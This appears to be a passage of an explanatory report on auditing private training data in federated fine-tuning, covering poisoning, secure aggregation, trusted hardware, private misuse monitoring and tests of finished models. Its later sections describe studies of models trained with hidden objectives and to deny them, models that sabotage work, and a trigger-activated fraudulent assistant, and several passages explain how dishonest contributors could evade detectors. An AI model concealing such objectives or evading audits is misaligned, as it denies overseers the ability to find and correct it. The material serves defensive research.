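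Those harmful contributors had trained on wrong words in place of the right ones, which makes a model write worse text. The experiments don't show whether the method would detect training on fluent, helpful answers to harmful requests. The method also assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are harmful, that nobody uses false names, and that nobody deliberately imitates honest updates. *FedDetox* (2026) screens the data on the contributors' own devices instead of reading updates.

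### Masks that cancel

Everything described so far requires the coordinator to see each update. Contributors have a good reason to prevent this, as the keyboard example shows. Secure aggregation lets them hide their individual updates from the coordinator while still giving it the correct total.

Suppose two firms want to report increases of 3 and 5 in a model weight. Sums wrap around after 99, like hours on a clock, so 100 counts as 0. The firms secretly agree on a random number, say 40. The first firm adds it and sends 3 + 40 = 43. The second subtracts it and gets 5 − 40 = −35, which wraps around to 65, so it sends 65. The coordinator adds 43 and 65 to get 108, which wraps around to the correct total, 8. The coordinator can't learn anything about the first firm's increase from 43 alone, because the random number makes the firm equally likely to send any value from 0 to 99, whatever its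 real increase is.

With ten firms, each pair agrees on its own random number for every weight, so 45 sets of masks cancel in the total. If one firm loses its connection before it sends anything, its partners' masks remain in the total and spoil it. In the method of Bonawitz and colleagues, the firms therefore exchange encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining firms can help the coordinator remove the leftover masks. The method works even if a third of the participants drop out. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that pairing everyone with everyone takes a lot of work in large groups, and that a later version reduces this work by pairing each contributor with only a few others.

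The protection fails if nine of the ten firms share their updates with the coordinator, which can then subtract them from the total to obtain the tenth firm's update. Otherwise the coordinator learns what the group did but not who did it. In the keyboard example, it would learn that at least one person had typed a certain word.

This makes an auditor's job much harder. In the earlier example with five firms, the coordinator would see only a total of 10.3, which could just as well come from five honest firms that each reported about 2. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that the server can no longer trace a suspicious update to a particular contributor. The median and Krum don't work on masked updates either, because they need to sort or compare individual updates, and the masks cancel only when the coordinator adds the updates together. *Advances and Open Problems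 in Federated Learning* (2019) therefore describes privacy and robustness as in tension.

| Defence | What it requires | Possible with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | Each update | Not in their usual form |
| Detector trained on harmful updates | Each update | Not in its usual form |
| Limit on the size of each update | Proof that each hidden update is within the limit | Yes, at extra cost |
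| Noise for differential privacy | The total | Yes |
| Testing or repairing the combined model | The combined model | Yes |

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) partly gets around the problem by using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A coordinator can approximate this point by averaging the updates several times, each time giving less weight to those far from the previous average. Since every step is an average, secure aggregation can handle it. But each contributor has to calculate its own weight, because only it can see its update, and a dishonest contributor could misreport its distance. The method also reduces an outlier's influence without identifying who sent it.

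A limit on the size of each update would stop a firm from reporting 6.0 when the limit is 1.5, but not from sending harmful updates of ordinary size, like those in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. Their repair still works under secure aggregation because it uses only the combined model.

### A limit on each contributor's influence

Differential privacy protects contributors in another way, by limiting how much any one of them can change the result of training. In federated training, it usually works by cutting every update down to a maximum size and adding random noise to the total. Take any possible outcome, such as "the finished assistant recommends a certain website". The definition requires that

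P(outcome with the firm) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the firm) + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stricter, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

This also limits poisoning. Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is negligible, and the assistant would have a 1% chance of recommending the website if the dishonest firm stayed away. If the firm takes part, that chance can rise to at most about 1.65%, because e^0.5 is about 1.65.

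*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) explains that the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε) for a group of k contributors. Three firms working together could raise the probability from 1% to at most 4.5%, and six could raise it to at most 20%. For ten, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. A firm with five invented members counts as six contributors, so false names weaken this defence too. *PRECAD* (2021) makes the same point about groups of malicious contributors. The real effect may be much smaller than these upper limits.

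The same work on certified robustness uses the rule to derive a guarantee for classifiers. Suppose a classifier's probabilities, averaged over the randomness of training, are 90% for the right class and 5% for the next. With ε at 0.5, no two contributors acting together could change which class comes first, but with ε at 1, the guarantee covers only a single contributor.

With ten firms, strong protection substantially reduces what the model can learn, because the noise has to hide any one firm's whole contribution, which is a tenth of the total. With a million phones, each person's share is so small that far less noise, relative to the total, can hide it. The appliance firms would also lose some of the benefit of working together, because noise that hides one firm's data tends to hide a fault that only that firm's customers have reported.

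Differential privacy also limits what an auditor can learn. Suppose an investigator who has only the finished model tests whether the seventh firm's data went into it. The chance of detecting the firm's participation when it took part is at most e^ε times the chance of a false alarm when it didn't, plus δ. If the investigator accepts false alarms 5% of the time and ε is 0.5, the test will detect the firm's participation at most 8.2% of the time. This limit holds for any test, whether the firm's data were harmless or poisoned. It doesn't apply to a coordinator that sees the separate updates before adding the noise, but with secure aggregation the coordinator sees only their total.

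### What the shared model gives away

Federated training without such noise can expose the data it was meant to protect. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four contributors fine-tune language models over 60 rounds, using each training example only once. One of their data sets contained emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker in their experiments was another contributor, who already receives the shared model in every round.

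The researchers gave each model the first 80% of an email from the training data and let it write the rest. The Llama model with 8 billion weights reproduced the ending almost exactly in 0.4% of cases in the first ten rounds and 1.5% in the last ten. The rate was 1.0% for a model with 1 billion weights and 2.0% for one with 13 billion, so larger models tend to leak more.

These percentages are small, but some of the completions contained personal details. The researchers took the 30% of completions that were closest to the originals and checked them by hand for names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links. After 60 rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 44 of 118 such details correctly, compared with 14 of 84 after three rounds. Having 80% of an email makes the rest much easier to predict, and the base model may already have been trained on some of the Enron emails,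 which have long been public. But the models also produced text close to the training data when they were given no part of an email, and a contributor who compared the shared model from one round to the next could recover more.

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this leak, because the text comes out of the combined model. Guo and colleagues tried several remedies, but each had drawbacks. Differential privacy reduced the leak considerably but made the models learn less from the data. Training only adapters kept the leak low in the two smallest models, which had also learned little, but the 13-billion-parameter model still leaked soon after training began. Starting from a base model with safety training reduced the leak but didn't stop it.

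At a leak rate of 1.5%, a competitor who already had most of each conversation could complete about 75 of the ten firms' 5,000 examples almost word for word. The coordinator could try the same method to look for harmful data, but if 50 of the examples were harmful, it could expect to recover fewer than one, and only if it already knew how they began. It also could not tell from the recovered text which firm had supplied the example.

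## Can private data be checked without being disclosed?

Private data can be checked to some extent without being disclosed. Software can inspect the ten firms' examples without any outsider reading them, but the coordinator also needs evidence that each firm trained on those same examples. Some methods provide this evidence, but they are slow, depend on special hardware, or require an auditor to read some of the data.

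### Screening on the contributor's own device

In *FedDetox*, researchers at the University of Tokyo moved the screening to where the data are stored. They designed it for honest contributors who don't know that their files contain harmful text, for example in old chat logs.

The coordinator first trains a small detector, which the researchers call a guardian. It learns from about 14,000 examples to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights. The guardian has only 25 million weights, so a phone can run it. Before training, each contributor's device uses the guardian to check every request in its data.

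Training uses pairs of answers to the same request, and the model learns to prefer one to the other. If the guardian flags a request, the device keeps the example but makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and the original harmful answer the rejected one.

The researchers tested this with ten contributors, two of whom took part in each of 100 rounds. They fine-tuned a small version of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, on about 16,000 requests, 40% of them harmful:

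| Model | Openly harmful requests answered | Unsafe requests answered, second test | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 24.0% | 46.9% |
| Trained without screening | 30.8% | 44.0% | 33.9% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 25.6% | – | – |
| Flagged examples turned into refusals | 14.0% | 25.0% | 38.9% |

Deleting the flagged examples helped only a little, which the researchers attribute to the model never seeing what it should refuse. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the added refusals, which could number several thousand, than from keeping harmful text out. The method also helped a version of the model without safety training, which answered 62.8% of the openly harmful requests before training and 15.8% afterwards. It was much weaker against an automated search for wordings that get past refusals. The search succeeded 61% of the time, compared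 with 67% against the original model and 77% against the one trained without screening.

The guardian checks only the request. The dishonest appliance firm's examples pair ordinary questions about leaking dishwashers with fraudulent replies, so the questions would contain nothing for the guardian to flag.

A dishonest firm also controls the device, so it can switch the guardian off or run it on a clean file, and the coordinator receives an ordinary-looking update either way. It can test examples on its own copy of the guardian to find out in advance which ones pass. On-device screening could still help an honest firm that has bought tampered replies from a contractor. The researchers call the extra computing negligible because the guardian is much smaller than the model, but they give no measurements.

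### Proofs about an update nobody sees

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, make it possible to check a contributor without trusting its device. One party convinces another that a hidden value meets some condition without revealing anything else about the value.

Such proofs often start with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A firm that has committed to a number can't change it later, and nobody else can read it. With some kinds of commitment, anyone can do simple arithmetic on the sealed numbers. For example, the coordinator can combine commitments to 3 and 5 into a commitment to 8 without learning any of the three numbers.

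Suppose a firm's hidden number is 13, and it has to prove that the number lies between 0 and 15:

1. The firm commits to 13.
2. It writes 13 in binary, as 1101, and commits to each of the four digits separately.
3. It proves that each sealed digit is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
4. From the sealed digits, the coordinator computes a commitment to 8 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1. The firm proves that this commitment and the first one hide the same number.

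Four binary digits can't represent anything above 15, so the number must be in range. The coordinator has learned nothing else about it.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) used range proofs to limit the size of updates under secure aggregation. A firm whose update exceeds the limit can't produce a valid proof, so the coordinator rejects the update without seeing it.

The overhead depends on the length of the update. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) reported that their version adds about 10% to the data that contributors send, and that a contributor can process 250,000 numbers in under 80 seconds. The adapter for a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, from the example at the start, has 262,144 numbers. If the time grows in proportion, an adapter for 64 such matrices would take about an hour and a half per round, which would be acceptable for ten firms but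 too slow for phones.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) can check a hidden update with any agreed calculation, not just a size limit, as long as only a limited share of contributors is dishonest. Each contributor splits its update into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, and the others check the pieces together. With 100 contributors, 10% of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for a small model that recognises handwritten digits.

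None of this proves that the data are harmless, because a harmful update can be smaller than the honest ones, as in the earlier two-number example. A coordinator could in principle use *EIFFeL* to run the simple classifier that Tao and colleagues trained on harmful updates, but the classifier would recognise only the kinds of harm in its training data.

A firm could instead prove that its update came from a particular sealed file. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a proof for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step, though checking it took a fraction of a second. One of the appliance firms makes 50 training steps per round, so proving a round would take twelve and a half hours for a model that size. An 8-billion-weight language model is 800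 times larger. The proof also doesn't cover the file's content. The firm would need a further proof that an agreed detector had passed every example, and the detector could still miss some harmful ones.

### Screening inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs known code on data its operator cannot read. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that the data is meant to stay unreadable even if the provider has full administrator access to the server. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (2024) contrasts such hardware with methods that only verify a computation's output and leave the data and the model's weights exposed.

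The ten firms could use one as follows:

1. The coordinator publishes the code of a screening and training program, and the firms inspect it.
2. The processor loads the program into sealed memory and computes its fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. This step is called attestation.
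4. Each firm checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program. If both are right, the firm sends its examples in encrypted form, and only the sealed program can decrypt them.
5. The program screens the examples and reports pass or fail. If they pass, it trains the model on them and releases only the finished weights.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* compares the hardware to a vault that proves it is authentic before anyone puts anything in it.

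Because the same program screens the data and trains on them, a firm can't submit one file for screening and train on another. The program can examine all 5,000 examples together, so it could detect harm that arises only from the combination, or do a trial training run. This restores most of the checking that a fine-tuning service can do, without a person reading the files.

The data still have to leave the firms, though in encrypted form, so the firm whose country forbids this couldn't take part. It could instead run the sealed program on its own premises and send only the update, but the program would then have access to only that firm's examples.

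A single pass-or-fail result reveals very little about a file, but 20 different yes-or-no checks could distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possible contents. The firms should therefore approve every check and limit how often the coordinator can run one. They also need a way to handle examples flagged by mistake, because nobody at the coordinator can read the flagged examples to see whether they are harmful. The program could return each firm's flagged examples to that firm for review, but a dishonest firm would then learn which ones to reword.

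Google already uses sealed hardware in a federated system. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025) describes how Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, finds commonly typed words that its dictionary lacks. Phones upload encrypted words, and sealed servers process them only with programs that Google has listed in a public log. The servers add noise for differential privacy before releasing the results. This system counts words and doesn't fine-tune a language model, but the ten firms would need much the same combination of encryption and attestation.

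In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that sealed hardware slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7%. Training on several processors slows down much more, because the processors have to encrypt everything they exchange. Lee, Wang and colleagues measured training steps that took eight times as long on average in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). Training small adapters that fit on one processor would avoid most of this slowdown.

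Attestation identifies the program, but someone still has to check that the program does what its operator claims. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's Private AI Compute, a separate service for running AI models, because its code is closed and outsiders can't inspect even the compiled program. A firm that received only a fingerprint of such a program would have to take Google's word for what the program does.

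### When someone can open the machine

The chips themselves have weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers presented *Battering RAM*, an attack that defeated protections from Intel and AMD using a $50 device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail*, published the same month, used equipment costing under $1,000 against newer machines. The attack extracted the secret keys behind attestation, which allowed an unprotected machine to pass as a sealed one. The paper showed that this could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI processors.

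These attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against them. If the dishonest firm among the ten runs the sealed program on its own premises, it has all the access it needs to forge a pass, but if a cloud company runs the program, the firm would need help from an employee there.

Some attacks don't need physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA published *StackWarp*, an attack that a malicious operator could carry out through software on AMD processors. AMD has issued fixes, and manufacturers can often repair such flaws by updating the chip's software. The firms must then check that the machine has the update before they send it anything.

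### A fingerprint of the training file

Firms can also commit to the contents of their training files without special hardware. Each firm publishes a fingerprint of its file before training. An auditor can later ask to see parts of the file and use the fingerprint to check that the firm hasn't replaced them.

A firm can commit to many examples at once by building a tree of fingerprints. With four examples, it computes a fingerprint of each, then one from the first two fingerprints, one from the last two, and a final one from those two results. The firm publishes only this last one, called the root. If the auditor asks for the third example, the firm supplies it along with the fingerprint of the fourth and the combined fingerprint of the first two. The auditor then recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For 5,000 examples, the auditor needs only 13 extra fingerprints,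 about 400 bytes. The firm should add a random number to each example before fingerprinting it, because otherwise a competitor could guess a short reply and test the guess.

This keeps the data private only until the auditor looks at them. Suppose five of a firm's 500 examples are harmful. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read about 225, nearly half of the file. A firm with confidential data may find that no better than handing over the whole file. The auditor could instead run the inspection in sealed hardware, and the commitment would ensure that the inspected file is the one the firm fixed in advance.

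The auditor must still check that training on the file produced the update. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure that does this a "proof of training data". The trainer commits to the data, their order and the settings, and saves the model's weights at intervals. The auditor then picks some of these intervals and repeats the training done in each.

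If one of the appliance firms ran 50 training steps per round and saved the model after every ten, there would be five stretches to check. If the firm cheated in one stretch and the auditor repeated one at random, the chance of catching it would be 20%. If both did this every round, the chance of catching the firm at least once in ten rounds would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Repeating a calculation on a different processor can give a different result, because processors round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow during training. The auditor therefore has to accept a result that is only close, and a dishonest firm could try to hide a small change within that margin. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the margin by having the trainer record how it rounded certain results. Three types of graphics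 processor then produced exactly the same weights for an image classifier and for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards.

### Were any other data used?

Choi and colleagues also use a test that requires less computation. A model usually predicts a text better just after training on it, and part of this improvement fades later. The auditor can measure the improvement on each example the trainer listed. If the trainer listed 500 polite replies but trained on only half of them, the other half won't show the usual improvement.

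This works only for examples that the auditor knows about. If the firm trained on all 500 listed replies plus 50 unlisted ones, the model would still improve on the listed ones as expected, and the auditor wouldn't know what else to measure. A firm can prove that it used certain data by producing only those data and showing their effect, but to prove that it used nothing else, it must account for the entire training run.

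For a small fine-tuning job, the auditor can start from the shared model, repeat all 50 steps on the committed file, and compare the result with the firm's update. If they match exactly, the committed file is enough to explain the update, and any secret examples made no difference to it. Choi and colleagues focused mainly on large models, where repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training.

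Even an exact match doesn't show that the file is safe. A firm could commit to a file that looks harmless but produces a harmful model, and pass all of these checks without cheating.

### What the finished model reveals about its data

An outsider without a commitment or any training records can still use dataset inference to test whether a model was trained on a particular data set. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Xiong, Wang and colleagues developed a version that needs only the model's text output and access to a fine-tuning service. They intended it for copyright owners who suspect that a company has used their work.

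The tester splits the suspected data set in two and fine-tunes the model on one part. The model completes texts from the other part before and after the fine-tuning, and the tester compares the completions. The change should be larger if the model was already trained on the data, because a little training restores what later training had partly overwritten. For comparison, the tester repeats the procedure with similar data that the model was certainly never trained on. A statistical test then gives a p-value, roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had never been trained on the suspected data either.

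The test gave a p-value of 0.00006 for books known to be in GPT-3.5's training data and 0.711 for books that weren't. Xiong and colleagues put the cost of a test on GPT-3.5 at about $156. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, they could compare training texts with unused texts from the same sources. Given one randomly chosen data set of each kind, the test would rank the one used in training higher about 98% of the time.

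The comparison data are the weak point. If the unseen texts differ from the suspected ones in age or style, the test may detect that difference rather than whether the model was trained on the suspected texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this leaves most such tests unable to support an accusation, because nobody knows how often they would wrongly implicate a company. They recommend planting random text in advance. An appliance firm could generate 100 random order numbers and put one in its file. If the finished model wasn't trained on that file, there is a 1% chance that it will assign that number a higher probability than the other 99.

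A coordinator could adapt this idea by asking each firm to add a random marker to the file that an auditor has inspected. If the marker had no effect on the update, the firm probably trained on something else. But a dishonest firm could train on both the marker and its poisoned examples.

Dataset inference, like the test by Choi and colleagues, requires the tester to already have the data in question. An investigator with a known collection of harmful examples could test whether the ten firms' assistant was trained on it, but couldn't discover an unknown collection. A high p-value doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the data, because the effect may have been too weak to detect. The method of Xiong and colleagues also requires fine-tuning access, which OpenAI is withdrawing from its self-serve platform.

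### Monitoring use without reading it

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer private checks, but these cover how customers use a model, not how it was trained. Many business customers want zero data retention, meaning the provider discards their requests and the model's answers after processing them. Automated filters can then examine each request only by itself, so they may miss an attack split across many requests.

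In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all customer data for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Many regulated companies couldn't accept this. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), they would have had to notify their own customers and rework contracts.

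Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* set out a compromise in September, and the public beta opened on 23 November. The 30 days of data now stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The scans check for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials.

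If the software finds suspicious transcripts, it creates a "Safety Case". *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, lists theLLM-independent contents of the case as the category of harm, the case's status and the transcripts' identifiers, but not their text. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the conversations.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version still under development in August, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity and can decide whether to act against the customer. The customer sees the full alert and may share the content to appeal. The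 exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because US law requires it to report them.

The rollout began in September, but in late November the system was still available only to a small group of companies, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms.

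Neither company's announcement explained exactly how its software reads encrypted content that its staff can't. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Sealed hardware is probably part of the method. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists confidential computing (processing in sealed hardware) and attestation among the relevant technologies in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He counts appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which keeps requests and answers encrypted in attested hardware while the model processes them (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

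Much of this could carry over to training data. Each of the ten firms could encrypt its examples with its own keys, and the coordinator's software could scan them and report only a category and a severity. The firms' lawyers might accept this more readily than they would accept an outside auditor, since banks with similar worries helped design Anthropic's system.

The hard part would be making sure the scanned data are complete. Requests to Claude pass through a service that Anthropic or its cloud partner runs, so it can record all of them. In a federated run, the training examples never pass through the coordinator's machines, so a dishonest firm can leave the poisoned ones out of the scanned folder. The firms would still need a commitment with repeated training, or sealed hardware that both scans the data and trains on them. Even Anthropic's present system doesn't automatically cover files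 that customers upload through a separate function, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

It also matters who receives the alert. Anthropic leaves the investigation to the customer, which makes sense when the customer is the victim of a stolen password or of an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. A dishonest appliance firm would ignore an alert about its own file. OpenAI's arrangement suits this case better, because the coordinator would learn the category and severity and could exclude the firm. But the coordinator would have to exclude it without seeing the evidence, and an honest firm could clear itself of a false alarm only by disclosing some of the data it wanted to protect.

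### The options side by side

| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on the contributor's device | Nothing to an outsider, but it helps honest contributors | The contributor | Probably small; *FedDetox* has no measurements | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proof about an update | The hidden update stays within agreed limits | The cryptography; for *EIFFeL*, also most of the other contributors | Up to 80 seconds per 250,000 numbers with *ACORN* | Research |
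| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The update came from a particular sealed file | The cryptography | About 15 minutes per step for 10 million weights | Too slow for large language models |
| Screening and training in sealed hardware | An agreed program checked the data and trained on them | The chip maker, whoever has access to the machine, and those who reviewed the program | Under 7% for most requests to a model; about eightfold for training on several processors | In use for other private processing |
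| Commitment with repeated training | The file is unchanged, and the repeated steps used it | The auditor, who reads some of the data | The repeated share of the training | Commitments are ready; proofs of training data are research |
| Dataset inference | A known data set was probably used | Whoever chose the comparison data | About $156 for a test on GPT-3.5 | Research |
| Private monitoring by Anthropic or OpenAI | Nothing about training data; it flags suspicious use | The company's software and, with Anthropic, the customer's reviewers | Storage fees with Anthropic | Public beta (Anthropic), small group of customers (OpenAI) |

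## Can testing the finished model replace inspecting the data?

Testing can replace part of the inspection. The coordinator of the ten appliance firms has the combined model even if secure aggregation hides every update, and it can test that model without any disclosure from the firms. Testing works regardless of who supplied the data or whether anyone lied about it. It may also reveal harmful behavior that doesn't appear in any single file, such as emergent misalignment. But a test covers only the situations the tester thinks of, and the training data are often the best guide to what to test.

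### Standard safety questions

The simplest test puts a fixed list of harmful requests to the model and counts how often it complies, much as Azure tests a customer's model before release. One such list, HEx-PHI, has 330 requests in 11 categories, including malware and physical harm. Suppose the assistant refuses all 330. If it normally complied with a share q of such requests, the chance of this result would be

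(1 − q)^330

This falls below 5% once q exceeds about 0.9%, so the coordinator can be fairly confident that the real rate is lower than that.

The result holds only for requests like those on the list. The assistant could refuse all 330 and still send customers to the fraudulent repair site whenever a message contains the dishonest firm's trigger.

### Agents that investigate a model

An AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, can look for problems that a fixed list of requests misses. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built one from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. It can question the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare their answers, run the 330-request test, adapt that test to what it has found, and write small programs. It can also read the training data, either one example at a time or in summary.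 It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers tried the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful, although content screening had found nothing wrong with their training data, and five were harmless. The agent audited each model 20 times. The table shows how often it detected the harmful models when the threshold for an alarm allowed false alarms in 1% of the audits of harmless ones:

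| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The 330-request test | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and the 330-request test | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and an adapted test | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

An agent that only asked the model questions did hardly better than chance, since random alarms at this rate would catch 1%. An agent that could also read the training data could work out what to try. It could notice an odd phrase in the examples, put that phrase in front of a harmful request and see whether the model complied. A fine-tuning service can give an agent access to the training data, but a federated coordinator can't.

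The exact figures are imprecise because the five harmless models went through 100 audits in total. A 1% false alarm rate therefore means one audit, and a single unlucky score can move the threshold. With no false alarms allowed, the agent with all its tools detected only 6.2%. Results were much steadier when a second agent read the reports of ten separate audits and then gave its own score. When the audits used only the data and questions to both models, the second agent detected 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

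Suppose a provider ran the agent with all its tools on 1,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them harmful. It would catch five or six of the ten and raise about ten false alarms. People could investigate that many, but almost half of the harmful models would get through. Some of the false alarms might also be worth knowing about, because the agent sometimes gave a high score to a harmless job that had weakened the model's refusals. The agent was built on Sonnet 4, which is now an old model, and one built on a newer model would probably do better.

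### Contests with a hidden behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a 2025 contest that compared human auditors with and without access to the training data. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to act in ways it had learned reward models (programs that score answers during training) rate highly, even when users would not want it to. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

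Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send requests to the model, and it failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. The fairest comparison is with the third team, which had the weights but also used the model only through requests. It succeeded in ten researcher-hours by searching the data for names and terms it had come across during the investigation.

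The contest probably makes inspecting data look easier than it is. The revealing documents made up only 0.01% of one data set, but they described the reward models' supposed preferences outright, whereas a list of old bird names contains no such explanation. There were also only four teams, and they differed in size and experience.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an agent, which let them repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated a model without access to its training data, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had another model write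 many different text openings for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal state helped less.

How hard a model was to audit depended heavily on how it had learned its behaviour. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour were the easiest. The hardest had learned from example conversations and then been trained not to confess, using the more effective of two methods. The success rate on these averaged 22.2% across the tools. The appliance firms' data are also example conversations, so their assistant may be closer to the hard cases. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would have reported one in a normal model.

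Human auditors can still add a lot. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an agent and a human auditor examined five models, three of which would sabotage work for Anthropic. Together they classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest evidence was in a few conversations among thousands. The human found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The task was easier because nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage.

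### Detectors that read activations

A detector can also use a model's activations instead of its answers. The usual kind is a linear probe, which works like Tao and colleagues' classifier for updates but takes activations as input instead of weight changes.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a probe for fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. It reads the activations in the model's 32nd layer at the end of a request and estimates whether the request is harmful. The researchers trained it on several fine-tuned versions at once, some ordinary and some harmful, so that it would learn signs of harm that survive fine-tuning. On 14 test sets, its accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 100%, even for kinds of fine-tuning it wasn't trained on. OpenAI's moderation model, which reads only the text, caught almost none of the harmful requests in the seven harmful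 sets.

This probe checks requests while people are using the model, so somebody has to run it. A provider that hosts the appliance firms' assistant could do that, but if each firm runs its own copy, the dishonest firm can leave the probe out. The researchers also didn't test the probe against people who know about it and adapt to it.

Such detectors can still find harm in a fine-tuned model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that new probes fitted to each fine-tuned model scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores were close to those for the base models, but a coordinator might also have to fit new probes to each fine-tuned model.

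Other methods examine the model before release. *CANARY* (2026) runs the same unlabelled prompts through the base and fine-tuned models and compares their activations, without having either model write an answer. It filters out changes that concern only style and scores the rest. A coordinator could do this because it has both models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent with access to the differences in activations identified the subject of the training data much better than agents that could only question the model. Such an agent might discover that the appliance assistant had also been trained on something unrelated to appliances. The method works best when the training was narrow, though, and ten firms' mixed data would probably leave a fainter trace.

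### Training the model a little further

In November 2026, a research team proposed using fine-tuning as a test. An auditor writes examples of a suspected behaviour and briefly trains the model on them, allowing only a small share of the adapter's weights to change. This is enough to bring out a behaviour the model already has in some hidden form, but teaching it a new one takes more weights or more training.

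*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes pretends to have run a program. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that caused this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's weights on each of the three behaviours. For pretending to have run a program, the model reached 64% of the score it reached when all the adapter's weights were trained, and for the other two it reached 0%. Training all the weights removed the difference between the behaviours, because the model could then learn any of them.

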